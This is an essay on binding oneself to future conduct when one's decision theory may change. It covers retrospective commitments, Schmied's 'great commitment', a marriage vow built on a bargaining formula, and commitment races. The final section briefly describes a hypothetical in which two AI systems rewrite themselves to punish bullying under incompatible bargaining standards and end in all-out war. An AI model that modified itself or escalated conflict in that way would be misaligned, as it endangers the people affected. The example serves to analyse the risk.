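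*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) attributes the CDT hitchhiker's trouble to a lack of enforcement. But enforcement would not help if the hitchhiker had promised to do "whatever I then think is rational". If she had become a CDT agent by the time she was due to pay, a court enforcing that promise would have to let her keep the money.

A deferring commitment can help someone who expects that she won't act on her own theory, perhaps because she will panic or give in to temptation. It then works like a resolution to follow a doctor's orders. But it doesn't protect against a change in the orders, which is what worries someone who expects to change her theory.

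### An illustration with two drivers

Suppose that at time 0 a woman thinks she has a 0.5 chance of later holding CDT, a 0.3 chance of holding EDT and a 0.2 chance of being updateless. Some years later her car breaks down in the desert. Being rescued is worth $1,000,000 to her. A driver arrives who can predict perfectly what she would do in the city, and she will keep any commitment she has made.

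One kind of driver rescues only people who will pay him $1,000. Another kind is insulted by money and rescues only people who will not pay. At time 0 the agent knows that both kinds exist, but if she chooses a fixed commitment, she writes only "pay". The table gives the expected value of each wording with each kind of driver.

| Wording | Driver rescues only people who will pay | Driver rescues only people who will not pay |
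|---|---|---|
| No commitment | $199,800 | $1,000,000 |
| Fixed ("pay") | $999,000 | $0 |
| Deferring | $199,800 | $1,000,000 |
| Retrospective | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |

With the driver who wants payment, the fixed wording makes her pay regardless of which theory she has come to hold. He foresees this and rescues her, so she gets $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000. Under the deferring wording, she will keep the money if she has become a CDT or EDT agent, so he leaves her in the desert and she gets nothing. She pays only if she has become updateless, which has probability 0.2, so the wording's expected value is 0.2 × $999,000 = $199,800. Under the retrospective wording, she always pays. A CDT agent thinks she should have bound herself to pay because this would have caused the driver to stop. An EDT agent thinks so because it would have been evidence that he would stop. An updateless agent would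 pay anyway.

Under the fixed wording, the driver who takes money as an insult leaves her in the desert with $0, because she would insist on paying him. Under the deferring wording, a CDT or EDT agent keeps her money in the city because paying would gain her nothing, and an updateless agent keeps it because not paying is the policy that gets her the lift. The driver therefore rescues her under all three theories, and she gets $1,000,000. The retrospective wording also yields $1,000,000, since by each theory she should have bound herself not to pay drivers like this one.

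The deferring wording succeeds with the second driver only because he happens to want what a CDT or EDT agent would do anyway. If the chance of meeting him is x, the fixed wording is worth (1 − x) × $999,000, and the deferring wording is worth (1 − x) × $199,800 + x × $1,000,000. The fixed wording is therefore better than the deferring wording when x is below about 44%. The retrospective wording is at least as good as either for every x.

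If she had written the fixed wording as "pay drivers who want payment, and no others", it would have matched the retrospective wording in both columns. So the retrospective wording is most useful for exceptions she did not think of or did not bother to write down.

It also introduces a chance of error. Suppose she has a probability e of misjudging, when the time comes, what she should have bound herself to, and that a mistake leaves her in the desert. With these figures, x must be greater than roughly e for the retrospective wording to beat the bare instruction to pay. If she has a 10% chance of misjudging and only a 2% chance of meeting the second driver, she should simply promise to pay.

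The retrospective wording gives no extra protection when the prediction was made before the commitment. Suppose a perfect predictor filled the boxes in Newcomb's problem before time 0. People who make a fixed commitment to take only box B find $1,000,000 in it, because the predictor foresaw the commitment. Among people who use the deferring wording, those who become CDT agents take both boxes and get $1,000, while the others take only box B and get $1,000,000. With the same chances as before, people who use the deferring wording get $500,500 on average.

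The retrospective wording also averages $500,500. A CDT agent reasons that nothing she did at time 0 could have changed what was in the boxes, so she should not have bound herself to leave $1,000 behind. She also would not accept the fixed wording's higher average as a reason to have chosen it.

### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

The retrospective wording resembles a decision theory that Meacham constructs in his reply to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. He extracts what he calls the Binding Principle from their defence of standard decision theory. The principle is that if a theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, those results do not count against it.

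In one case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking any one piece gains her a little and cannot turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so under both CDT and EDT she should take it, whatever she expects to do about the rest. She takes every piece and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start to take a hundred pieces and stop, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden. According to the Binding Principle, her loss shows only that the ability to bind oneself is useful.

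Meacham shows that the principle would help EDT more than CDT. In his example, the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox whatever the predictor tells her. If she hears that she will win her bet, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she hears that she will lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. She can expect to lose $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. An EDT agent who can bind herself before the predictor speaks will commit to the Yankees and do just as well. But if the predictor in Newcomb's problem acted before a CDT agent was born, she cannot get the million by binding herself.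 The Binding Principle would therefore excuse EDT's failures but not CDT's best-known failure.

Meacham rejects the principle, comparing it with a defence of CDT that relies on tossing coins. In a case due to Gibbard and Harper, Death has predicted which of two cities a man will go to, and is waiting for him there. As soon as the man leans towards one city, the other is safer according to CDT. A coin that Death cannot predict would give him an even chance of surviving, but Meacham objects that a man with such a coin is in a different situation. Similarly, telling Eve that she would be fine if she could bind herself amounts to saying that she would be fine in a different situation.

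He does accept that a theory is not at fault for a disaster that no theory could avoid without binding. To show that this does not excuse CDT and EDT, he describes a rule that avoids the disaster. He calls it cohesive decision theory (an earlier draft has "committal"), and it tells an agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do. She ranks each complete strategy CS by

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

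where the sum runs over the possible worlds w. Here iu(w) is the value she initially gave to w, and ic(w : CS) is her initial probability for w on the supposition that she follows CS. Reading the supposition causally gives a causal version of the theory, and reading it as evidence gives an evidential one. She then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present situation. What she has learned still affects what she does, because a strategy can assign different acts to agents who have learned different things.

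Cohesive decision theory, like other updateless rules, does not require a promise. A retrospective commitment is for someone who may not accept any such theory later. It uses the same procedure but starts it from the date of the promise, and the later theory, T, determines whether to read the supposition causally or as evidence.

Meacham's formula leaves open what "initial" means, and in a long footnote he considers several answers. It could mean the first beliefs the agent ever had, though he finds this arbitrary. It could mean the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence at all, or those with which an ideal subject in her position would begin. Another version replaces her initial values with her current ones, and averages over what she now thinks her initial beliefs might have been:

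CoEU₂(CS) = Σ cr(ic_i) × Σ ic_i(w : CS) × u(w),

where the outer sum runs over her possible initial beliefs ic_i, cr(ic_i) is her current confidence that they were hers, and u(w) is the value she gives to w now. He even sketches a global version, in which one strategy covers every possible agent and each does her part in it. A promise avoids some of this arbitrariness, because it has a date on which the promiser really did hold certain beliefs.

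People have asked Meacham why anyone should act on her initial beliefs when she now has better ones. He replies that the objection assumes its conclusion. Acting on initial beliefs looks unreasonable if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends, but it is reasonable, even by the agent's current beliefs, if the word means what cohesive decision theory recommends. This answers the charge of incoherence but gives nobody a reason to adopt cohesive decision theory. For that, Meacham relies on the theory's verdicts in particular cases. Someone who has made a promise is in a stronger position, because she can say that she chose to be held to the beliefs she had when she made it.

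Cohesive decision theory, however, gives a worrying verdict in one of Meacham's cases. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go, even though she will probably drink. A retrospective promise could do the same harm if the agent imagines having bound herself perfectly when she had only a resolution. She should instead ask what she ought to have bound herself to with the means available at time 0.

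### Committing now and working out the details later

Elias Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, describes a near-perfect predictor who threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless his victim pays $100. Making the threat costs him a little, so he threatens only people he expects to pay. Everyone agrees that it would be good to bind oneself in advance to refuse. Schmied suggests that people should commit now to always doing whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to, instead of waiting to discover such cases one by one. He calls this "the great commitment" and leaves the question of what it covers to later research.

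Someone who has made the great commitment pays at the cash machine because she would have bound herself to pay before the driver found her, though she may still think paying is irrational. Schmied distinguishes decision theory, which studies which choices are rational, from "commitment theory", which studies how people should force their future selves to be irrational. He regards this mainly as a more palatable way to present FDT's recommendations, and says it is not the account he prefers.

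Schmied's great commitment is close to a retrospective commitment, but it does not specify whose standard determines what would have been good. Schmied acknowledges that it still needs an answer to the dispute between CDT and EDT. The commitment is retrospective if the promiser's later theory supplies that answer, but if her present theory does, it is a fixed commitment whose details she has not worked out. A commenter on Schmied's post noted that the difference could be large, since cooperating with distant civilisations whose choices resemble hers might be right under EDT but would not be under CDT.

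### Whether the great commitment is good by definition

Schmied's post calls the great commitment tautologically good and recommends making it as soon as possible. This is partly right. Given a theory, a date and a set of beliefs, some policy π* would be the best one to bind oneself to (ignoring ties, and cases like Eve's in which there is always a slightly better policy). By definition, binding oneself to π* is at least as good as binding oneself to any other policy.

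But the great commitment describes π* without saying what it contains. She may later misidentify the policy and incur the loss calculated for the two drivers. Other people may also be unable to tell what she has promised. A perfect predictor would know that "whatever it would have been good to promise" includes paying him, but an ordinary driver would probably prefer an explicit promise of $1,000.

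There may also be no settled fact about what it would have been good to promise. One reader of the post wondered whether he had just committed himself to insisting on $9 in a $10 ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer suggests how to divide the money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. If everyone knows that the responder will refuse less than $9, a proposer who prefers $1 to nothing will offer $9, so insisting on $9 looks like a good thing to have promised. But a proposer can reason the same way and bind herself never to offer more than $1, and if both do this, they get nothing. Each player's best promise depends on what the other had promised, and the instruction to do whatever it would have been good to promise does not resolve that dependence.

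Another commenter objected that one can always imagine a situation that punishes people for making exactly this commitment. Some attempts to construct one fail. The driver who takes money as an insult punishes people who pay, but someone who had made the great commitment would not pay him. A third driver, however, might leave behind anyone who had made the great commitment, whatever she would do in the city, and rescue someone who had promised nothing or had promised only to pay. The woman who made the great commitment cannot get him to rescue her by reasoning that it would have been good not to make it, because she has already made it.

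This refutes the claim that the commitment is good by definition, but it does little to show that making it is a bad idea. For any decision theory or promise, one can imagine someone who punishes it, and drivers of the third kind are presumably rare. Whether to make the great commitment then depends on its likely harms and benefits, and the same reader could reasonably prefer a few fixed promises.

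### Yudkowsky's objection

Schmied claims that someone who makes the great commitment becomes an FDT agent for all practical purposes. In a comment on Schmied's post, Yudkowsky objected that a CDT agent who makes it becomes Son-of-CDT instead. The retro-blackmail case showed that Son-of-CDT is vulnerable to predictions made before the commitment.

Yudkowsky added that Son-of-CDT loses every race to commit first. In the ultimatum game, for example, suppose a responder studied the proposer before she made her commitment, predicted that she would give way, and resolved to refuse anything below $9.99. When she later chooses a commitment, if she follows CDT, she will treat his resolve as a fact she can no longer influence, and the best policy by that standard is to offer him $9.99 and keep one cent. An FDT proposer would also consider that he made his demand because he had predicted how she would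 reason. If her reasoning led her to refuse such demands, he would have had no reason to make this one.

Schmied replies that people have practically no such problem, because before they made the commitment, nobody was predicting them accurately enough to matter. A predictor would have to distinguish someone who was going to make the great commitment from someone who was going to adopt FDT, and the two are very similar.

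The reply works for most human cases. A friend who judged a woman's character ten years ago was probably going by her temperament, not modelling how she would reason about commitments, so even an FDT agent could treat most of that judgment as settled. The reply works less well for a computer program, since someone may have copied the code before the program made any commitment. Anyone who gives this reply also concedes Yudkowsky's theoretical point, because they are arguing only that the two agents rarely differ.

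Someone who accepts FDT now but expects to become a CDT agent should make a fixed promise about any important old prediction she knows of. If she used the retrospective wording instead, her later self would conclude that the prediction was already beyond her influence.

### Deciding what counts as holding a theory

Any wording that mentions "the theory I come to hold" must define what counts as holding a theory. Suppose that in ten years the promiser is 45% confident in CDT, 30% in EDT and 25% in an updateless theory. She considers none of them more likely true than false. If the promise refers to the theory she finds most likely, it refers to CDT. If it requires her to weigh the theories by her confidence in them, it may lead to a different choice.

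When the boxes were filled before time 0, she should take both according to CDT. If she weighs the theories, she should take one, because she has 55% confidence in theories on which taking one is better by $999,000 and 45% in a theory on which it is worse by $1,000. The test makes no difference in the case of the driver who wants payment, since she should have bound herself to pay according to all three theories.

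She might also hold one theory about acts and another about policies. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schmied's post, suggested that CDT is right about which act is rational and FDT is right about which decision algorithm is rational. Someone who agreed with him could call herself a CDT agent and still follow an updateless policy. Yudkowsky replied that Easwaran had misdescribed FDT, which treats the output of a given algorithm as the thing to be decided rather than comparing algorithms. *coherent care*, a post on LessWrong, also argues against reconciling the theories by assigning them separate questions.

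A promise does not have to settle this dispute, but its wording must make clear which of her opinions counts. One workable test is which theory she actually uses to choose between acts in decisions the promise does not cover. This test would also make it harder for her to profess a convenient theory when payment is due.

### Fixing the dates

A retrospective commitment involves at least two dates. It has a person apply the theory she holds when the commitment falls due to the beliefs she held at time 0. The choice of time 0 limits what the commitment can cover. As a commenter on Schmied's post observed, the great commitment makes a person updateless only about what she learns *after* making it. If she binds herself on Tuesday, she has no reason to pay Omega over a coin she saw land tails on Monday.

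Her beliefs at time 0 should reflect her ignorance of mathematics. Suppose Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a distant digit in the square root of 2, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. At time 0 she gives odd and even equal chances, so binding herself to pay is worth $4,950, as with the coin. Later she calculates that the digit is odd, and realises that it could never have been even. Schmied argues that an approach that applies CDT to her dispositions *after* she has learned this requires her to refuse, whereas the great commitment requires her to pay. She should word her promise to make clear which of the two she means.

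The commitment should also specify whether the agent's initial or current values count. Meacham's original formula uses her initial values, and his second uses her current ones. The two formulas would give very different instructions to a woman who wanted four children when she married and now wants none.

### Second changes of mind and periods of doubt

In her promise, "my later theory" could mean the first theory she adopts after time 0 or whichever theory she holds at the time. If she becomes a CDT agent at forty and an EDT agent at fifty, the first reading holds her to CDT's interpretation for life, even though she no longer believes CDT. The second reading lets the content of the promise change again, which may be unfair to anyone who has relied on it. But it better fits the purpose of a retrospective commitment, which is to use her best understanding of what she should have promised.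 She could protect other people by saying that a new theory affects only situations that arise after she adopts it.

Whichever she chooses, changing her theory should not change time 0. Suppose she makes a retrospective commitment in 2027, a predictor studies her in 2029, she becomes a CDT agent in 2031, and she faces the boxes in 2032. If time 0 is still 2027, then by CDT's reasoning binding herself at that point would have influenced the prediction, so she should take only box B. If her conversion reset time 0 to 2031, the prediction would already be fixed and she would take both boxes. *Son of CDT*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, describes Son-of-CDT as keeping the original time 0. Any further agents it creates also keep the date on which the original CDT agent wrote the code.

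She may also have no theory when the commitment falls due, because she has lost confidence in her old one and not yet accepted another. If the promise doesn't cover this case, she could plausibly claim that it requires nothing of her. It could require her to follow the last theory she held, but that would bind her to a theory she had just found reason to doubt. A better default is to require the act she should have bound herself to according to every theory she takes seriously, and a fixed act if those theories disagree.

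The hitchhiker's promise might then read: "I will do what I should have bound myself today to do, according to the decision theory I am using when the time comes and given what I believe and want today. If I am using no settled theory then, I will do what I should have bound myself today to do according to every theory I take seriously. If those theories give different answers, I will pay."

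## Translating a promise into the terms of the later theory

A translated commitment, like the one in the marriage vow, starts from a written policy. How the couple wrote and defended theirs shows where translation becomes difficult. One of them, Vanessa Kosoy, posted a draft and asked readers why it might be a big mistake. The couple took a revised version of the vow in August 2021.

### What the couple vowed

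Under one of the three vows, the Vow of Honesty, neither spouse will set out to deceive the other without clear consent, or withhold anything the other would in hindsight prefer to know. The only exception is information that a third party shares in confidence, under an agreement that itself complies with the vows. Under the Vow of Concord, each spouse will always follow the policy that a bargaining formula selects, as if they had made every commitment that looked beneficial at the outset. A spouse who strays from the policy must return to it as soon as possible and, if possible, without leaving the other worse off.

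The Vow of Good Faith puts the spirit of the vows above the letter. If the spouses disagree about what the vows mean, the right interpretation is the one they would have agreed on at the wedding if they had understood the source of the dispute as well then as they do when it arises.

The vows lapse if the marriage ends or if the other spouse breaks them seriously or persistently. But a spouse can't use divorce to avoid them, because the Vow of Concord also governs the decision to divorce.

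Even the Vow of Honesty depends on a decision theory. A reader asked what would happen if kidnappers tortured one spouse into phoning the other to ask for passwords, since the captive would prefer to know them. Kosoy replied that "prefer to know" should mean preferring, in advance, a policy of revealing such information to a policy of withholding it. If the couple later judged each act only by its effects from that moment on, the same words might require the spouse who received the call to hand over the passwords.

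### The bargaining formula

The draft used the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which starts from a disagreement point, or what each side gets if they reach no agreement. The couple set it at never having married. The formula then calculates the most each spouse could gain without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. It selects the outcome that gives both the same fraction of their maximum gain, from among those where neither spouse can do better without the other doing worse.

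Suppose a couple are deciding how to divide their years between a city and a village. Compared with staying single, living in the city is worth 10 to the wife and 5 to the husband, and living in the village is worth 0 to her and 10 to him. If they spend a fraction p of their years in the city, she gets 10p and he gets 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p. Each could gain at most 10, so the formula makes their gains equal, which means 10p = 10 − 5p and p = ⅔. They spend two thirds of their years in the city, and each gets 6⅔.

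The disagreement point affects the result. If single life had been 2 units better for the husband, he would gain only 3 from the city and 8 from the village. Setting the fractions equal then gives p = (8 − 5p)/8, so p is 8/13, and they would spend about 62% of their years in the city instead of 67%.

In the final version, the couple replaced this formula with the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two gains. With the original numbers, the product is 10p × (10 − 5p), which is largest when p = 1, so they would live in the city all the time, and she would get 10 and he would get 5. Kosoy preferred the Nash solution because its result does not change when options it would not have selected are removed. A couple who have strayed from their policy can therefore still work out what is best from where they are. Kosoy thought the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have needed a hack to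 allow this.

### When the vow requires staying married

One reader, who had broken a similar vow in order to leave an unhappy marriage, urged Kosoy not to rule out leaving without her spouse's agreement. Kosoy answered with two sets of payoffs. In both, single life is worth 0, and the marriage has three equally likely outcomes. The first number in each pair is her payoff and the second is her spouse's.

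| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage is good for both | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Marriage is bad for her | (−1, ½) | (−½, 1) |
| Marriage is bad for her spouse | (½, −1) | (1, −½) |
| Expected value of never divorcing | (1/6, 1/6) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Expected value of staying only if both benefit | (1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3) |

With the first set, never divorcing is worth (1 − 1 + ½)/3 = 1/6 to each spouse. Staying only if both benefit is worth 1/3, because each gets 1 in one case and 0 in the other two. The vow therefore requires them to divorce if the marriage goes badly for either of them. With the second set, never divorcing is worth (1 − ½ + 1)/3 = 1/2, so the vow requires the unhappy spouse to stay.

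More generally, if one spouse loses L in a lopsided marriage and the other gains G, never divorcing is worth (1 + G − L)/3 to each. Whenever G is greater than L, this policy is better than staying married only when both spouses benefit. Both bargaining formulas give this result because the spouses have the same prospects at the wedding.

Kosoy expected miserable marriages to resemble the first set, since they tend to make both people miserable. The reader still wanted the promise to include an exit clause, because people facing divorce can't be trusted to reason well about it. For example, a spouse might be free to leave if she was miserable, the couple had tried therapy for six months, and she had felt better after a month apart. These conditions would mean the same thing under any decision theory.

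### The comment about later theories

Another reader asked why the couple needed so much jargon when they could promise to give each other's interests significant weight. He also worried about commitment races, in which people rush to bind themselves before others do. Kosoy replied that the formula specifies how much weight is "significant". It covers only commitments the spouses could make together, so in a game of Chicken they would toss a coin to decide who goes first. She added that the vow concerned how they treated each other and wasn't meant to commit them to a decision theory when dealing with outsiders.

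The reader suggested a closing line saying that they were committing to give each other's interests about as much weight as the formula implied, rather than to the literal formula. Kosoy then said more precisely that, whatever decision theory they came to believe in, they vowed to behave in the way that was "the closest analogue in that decision theory of the formal specification we gave here". She described the original framework as ordinary Bayesian sequential decision making, in which an agent compares policies by their expected utility under a prior, the probabilities the agent starts with.

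A footnote provides that if the spouses disagree about decision theory, they will defer to the most concrete "metadecision theory" they can agree on. The reader pointed out that the vow might be hard to fulfil, since the spouses didn't yet know which theory they would believe. Kosoy answered that at any moment they would use their best guess.

The promise to translate appears only in this discussion, not in the vows the couple took. But it is good evidence of what they meant, which matters because the Vow of Good Faith puts the spirit of the vows first. Kosoy promised an analogue of the formula, and the analogue may require different acts. The theory may also change more than once, because the couple always use their current best guess. The comment does not explain what makes one analogue closer than another.

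### What has to survive

With the Nash solution, the policy in the Vow of Concord is

π* = the policy π that maximises (U₁(π) − d₁) × (U₂(π) − d₂),

where U₁(π) and U₂(π) are the expected utilities of π for the two spouses, each calculated from that spouse's own prior, and d₁ and d₂ are what they could have expected without marrying. A translator could try to preserve the acts that π* requires, the payoffs it gives the spouses, the fairness of the division, or the practice of judging policies by what the couple believed at the wedding.

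If the acts can never change, the promise is just a fixed commitment and the later theory has no work to do.

The wedding-day standpoint is harder to give up. Suppose the spouses become CDT agents and translate the formula by bargaining over each act as it comes, using their current beliefs. With Kosoy's second set of payoffs, if the marriage has gone badly for one spouse, staying gives that spouse −½ and the other 1, while divorce gives both 0. The formula now selects divorce, because staying leaves the unhappy spouse worse off than single life. This translation keeps the product, the utilities and the disagreement point, and applies CDT as usual. But if the couple had expected to use it, each spouse's expected utility from the marriage at the wedding would have been only 1/3 instead of 1/2.

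CDT offers a closer analogue if the couple ask which policy the formula would have selected for them to bind themselves to at the wedding, as in a retrospective commitment. That policy is to stay. Kosoy called the vow's perspective "updateless", so a translation that isn't updateless probably misses the point of the vow.

Keeping the payoffs a policy promised can also conflict with keeping the division fair. Suppose a policy gives the wife 5 for certain and the husband a coin toss between 10 and nothing. By expected utility, each gets 5. If they both adopt the cautious attitude to risk described earlier, under which a one-half chance of a gain has a weight of one quarter, his toss is worth 2.5. Keeping the policy preserves what each will receive, but both now consider the division unequal. To make it equal again, they would have to give her less than the original policy did.

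### Two faithful translations that conflict

Translations of a promise can conflict even when they share the same notion of fairness and the same wedding-day standpoint. Suppose a couple expect at their wedding that one of them will get a job offer abroad, and think each is equally likely to get it. If they move, the one with the offer gains 6 and the other loses 2, compared with staying. Always moving therefore has an expected value of ½ × 6 − ½ × 2 = 2 for each of them, and the bargaining formula selects it.

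Ten years later, both have come to accept Γ-Maximin, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a range of probabilities. They now think that "equally likely" was more precise than their evidence justified, and that they should have said only that the wife had between a 20% and an 80% chance of being the one with the offer. The wife then gets the offer.

She proposes to keep the probability they had at the wedding. Γ-Maximin can treat a single probability as a range with no width, so always moving is still worth 2 to each of them, and they should move. Her husband proposes to use the range they should have had. If her chance was 80%, moving was worth 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4 to him. If it was 20%, moving was worth −0.4 to her. Staying put is worth 0 whatever the probability, so under his proposal they should stay.

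Both use the same formula and values and judge the policy from the wedding day, so neither is cheating. They disagree about whether the vow preserves the number they wrote down or the state of knowledge that number was supposed to represent.

Under the Vow of Good Faith, the couple would ask what they would have agreed on at the wedding if they had understood the dispute. If they could explain only the two readings to their earlier selves, those selves would probably choose to move, since they considered the odds even. If they could also explain the arguments for Γ-Maximin, their earlier selves would use the range and stay. A footnote to the actual vow favours the husband, because it assumes that the couple had the same knowledge and intellectual ability on their wedding day as they have when the dispute arises.

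Kosoy chose the wedding as the reference point because the couple understood each other well then. A later dispute might arise because their interests had diverged, and each would be tempted to read the vows in their own favour. Having to argue plausibly that their earlier selves would agree should limit that temptation. This requirement does less to resolve an honest disagreement like the one about the job, whoever acts as judge. The couple could have avoided that disagreement by promising to use "the probabilities we wrote down today", if they had thought of it.

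### Theories without utilities or policies

Several readers doubted that people have utility functions precise enough for the formula. One asked how the couple would compare taking out the rubbish with washing the dishes. Kosoy replied that in principle one can always work out someone's utility function by asking enough questions about which lotteries she prefers.

But the answers to these questions don't determine a utility function without a decision theory. Suppose the wife is indifferent between living in a town for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the city and a 30% chance of the village. If the city has a utility of 1 and the village 0, the town has a utility of 0.7 under expected utility theory. Under the cautious theory, a 70% chance has a weight of 0.7² = 0.49, so the town has a utility of 0.49. If the couple came to believe that the cautious theory described how she had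 always chosen, her utility function would change even though her preferences hadn't. The bargaining formula might then select a different policy.

A theory that only ranks outcomes would cause more trouble, because both formulas depend on how large one gain is compared with another gain to the same person. They don't need a common unit for the two spouses, so doubling all of one spouse's numbers doesn't change the result. But the husband couldn't work out from a ranking whether he is getting half or two thirds of what he could have had. The couple could still require that neither be worse off than if single, and that no alternative be better for both. In the example of the city and the village, every division of their years meets these requirements, so the couple would have no rule for choosing a fair one.

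A theory might also evaluate only the agent's current act. She could still write a policy as a list of acts, but the theory would give her no way to compare whole lists. If she follows the original list anyway, she is keeping a fixed commitment. A translated commitment should therefore include a default for theories that lack a close analogue, and the obvious default is the policy as first written.

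### Bargaining again after a change

Kosoy and her spouse did provide for changes in what they wanted. If their utility functions change, they bargain again, with the policy from the previous bargain as the disagreement point. Kosoy said that this avoids perverse incentives to change one's own utility function. If the disagreement point were still single life, the husband in the earlier example could get more years in the village by cultivating a taste for being single. He can't improve his position that way when the old policy is the disagreement point, because any new policy must be at least as good as the old one for both of them.

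She did not extend this rule to changes of decision theory, but one could try. Suppose the unhappy spouse in her second example becomes a CDT agent and proposes to bargain again using current beliefs. The old policy gives that spouse −½ and the other 1. Divorce would give both 0, which is worse for the other spouse, so the old policy stands, and a spouse could not escape the vow just by adopting a convenient theory.

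The rule still needs a date from which to judge the policies. In the example of the job abroad, if the couple judge by what they know now, the old policy gives the wife 6 and the husband −2. Staying would leave her 6 worse off, so they move. If they judge from the wedding day and use the range of probabilities, the old policy is worth −0.4 to each of them, while the new policy of never moving is worth 0. Both prefer the new policy, so they stay.

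Bargaining again may be most useful when only one spouse has changed decision theory. In that case, Kosoy has the couple look for a metadecision theory they both accept, but there may be none. The vow already lets them use different priors and utilities, so it could also let each value policies by their own theory. Suppose only the husband has adopted Γ-Maximin, and both value policies as of the wedding day. Always moving is worth 2 to her and −0.4 to him. Any change he would prefer is worse for her, so they keep the old policy. This rule seems better than Kosoy's, though it works only if both theories can assign values to policies.

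### Whether one may vow what one cannot foresee

One of Kosoy's readers objected that the couple would be different people in ten years, and that committing to a decision algorithm now meant expecting to do worse later, when they would have more information and experience. Kosoy replied that the Vow of Good Faith uses the new information, because the couple imagine giving it to their earlier selves. This answers the objection about information, but the couple would still have promised something whose content they could not foresee.

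Liberman, in *For Better or for Worse*, asks when people may make wedding vows that they are not sure they will keep. A permissible promise must meet five conditions. Its content must be morally permissible, and the promiser must be competent and free from coercion. She must also not deceive the other person, be firmly committed to keeping the promise, and be realistic about what she can do. She may still promise if she has doubts about outside circumstances and is open about them, as when she promises to meet a friend for lunch even though her child might fall ill. But if she doubts her own resolve, Liberman thinks she should not promise, because she would take on an obligation that she expects she may wrongly fail to meet. Liberman's *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty* (2019) applies the same distinction to campaign promises.

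A change of decision theory does not fit easily into this scheme. It happens within the promiser, but someone persuaded by a good argument has not shown a weak will. How to classify the change depends on how she expects to behave afterwards. If she thinks that as a CDT agent she would find the vow pointless and break it, she doubts her own resolve. By Liberman's standard, she should then not make the vow unless she can strengthen that resolve. If she expects to keep the vow whatever it turns out to require, she is unsure only about its content.

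Unknown content makes some of Liberman's conditions harder to meet, since a promiser cannot check in advance that an unspecified act will be permissible or within her power. She can partly solve this by excluding anything immoral or beyond her control. *The Promising Puzzle* raises a related difficulty by arguing that it is morally problematic to promise against the evidence, though our evidence often supports believing that we will succeed where many others have failed. A couple have no record of keeping promises under a theory that nobody has formulated, so they can only look at how they have dealt with other obligations that turned out more demanding than they expected.

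Liberman also holds that nobody can promise one thing while believing she is promising another. This still allows translated commitments, because people can intend to do whatever fits a description, as when a patient agrees to follow whatever treatment her doctor prescribes. But it limits what a translated promise can require. If a couple vow to share the risks of marriage fairly, and the nearest analogue under some future theory requires them to give their savings to strangers, they can reasonably say that they never promised that.

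A promise can leave something open and still have content. In *Promises and Consent*, Heir (2025) defends accepting promises to do things that require consent at the time, such as sexual promises. These promises are conditional on that consent, but Heir argues that the duty is still meaningful. The comparison gives only limited support to translated commitments, because in Heir's cases both people know which act they are talking about.

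The greater danger is being unable to leave. Liberman discusses the philosopher Dan Moller's argument that marrying is a mistake because love may well fade, and most people dread being in a loveless marriage. She answers that a wedding vow can be unconditional about how to treat a spouse but apply only while one remains a spouse, just as a priest's vow of obedience ends if he leaves the priesthood. The wedding vow is therefore rational only if divorce is available when needed.

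Kosoy's vow meets this condition only in part, because the same formula applies both to the marriage and to leaving it. Liberman thinks that severe unhappiness can justify breaking even a marriage promise, but the formula permits leaving only if the unhappiness outweighs what the other spouse gains from staying married. If the payoffs in the second set were all ten times larger, the unhappy spouse would be far more miserable and would still have to stay. Translating the vow adds the risk that a later theory will permit leaving in even fewer cases.

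The couple could reduce this risk by stating the right to leave in plain terms instead of translating it, like the reader's six months of therapy and month apart. But if the spouse who did badly always used that right, the marriage in the second set would be worth only 1/3 to each of them at the wedding, instead of 1/2.

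## Leaving room to revise the commitment

A right to leave lets someone end a commitment. If she wants to keep it but expects to find that she worded it badly, she needs a way to change what it requires. The retrospective wording lets her apply a new decision theory, but she must still judge policies by the beliefs she held at time 0, which may have left out something important. The earlier she commits, the more those beliefs are likely to have left out, but she can have strong reasons to commit early.

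### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose acts only by their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats itself unless it has to worry about its reputation. In Chicken, the first driver to throw away her steering wheel wins, because the other driver then does best to swerve. If two such agents are dividing a pie, the first to bind itself to a large demand can get most of it, so each wants to commit first.

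Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other by the time it decides, not on clock time. Suppose Ben will throw away his steering wheel on Friday, and Ann works this out on Monday by studying his character. She will plan to swerve, so his commitment influences her before he makes it. An agent can end up worse off just by thinking carefully about its opponent, which gives it a reason to commit before it has thought much.

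If both agents do this, the result can be disastrous. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think for a while about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

The couple dividing their years between a city and a village show how easily this could happen. The Nash solution gives the wife 10 and the husband 5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each 6⅔. If she has committed to the Nash solution and he to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each will treat the other's request as bullying. If they punish each other by refusing to marry, both get 0, although both would have done better under either solution.

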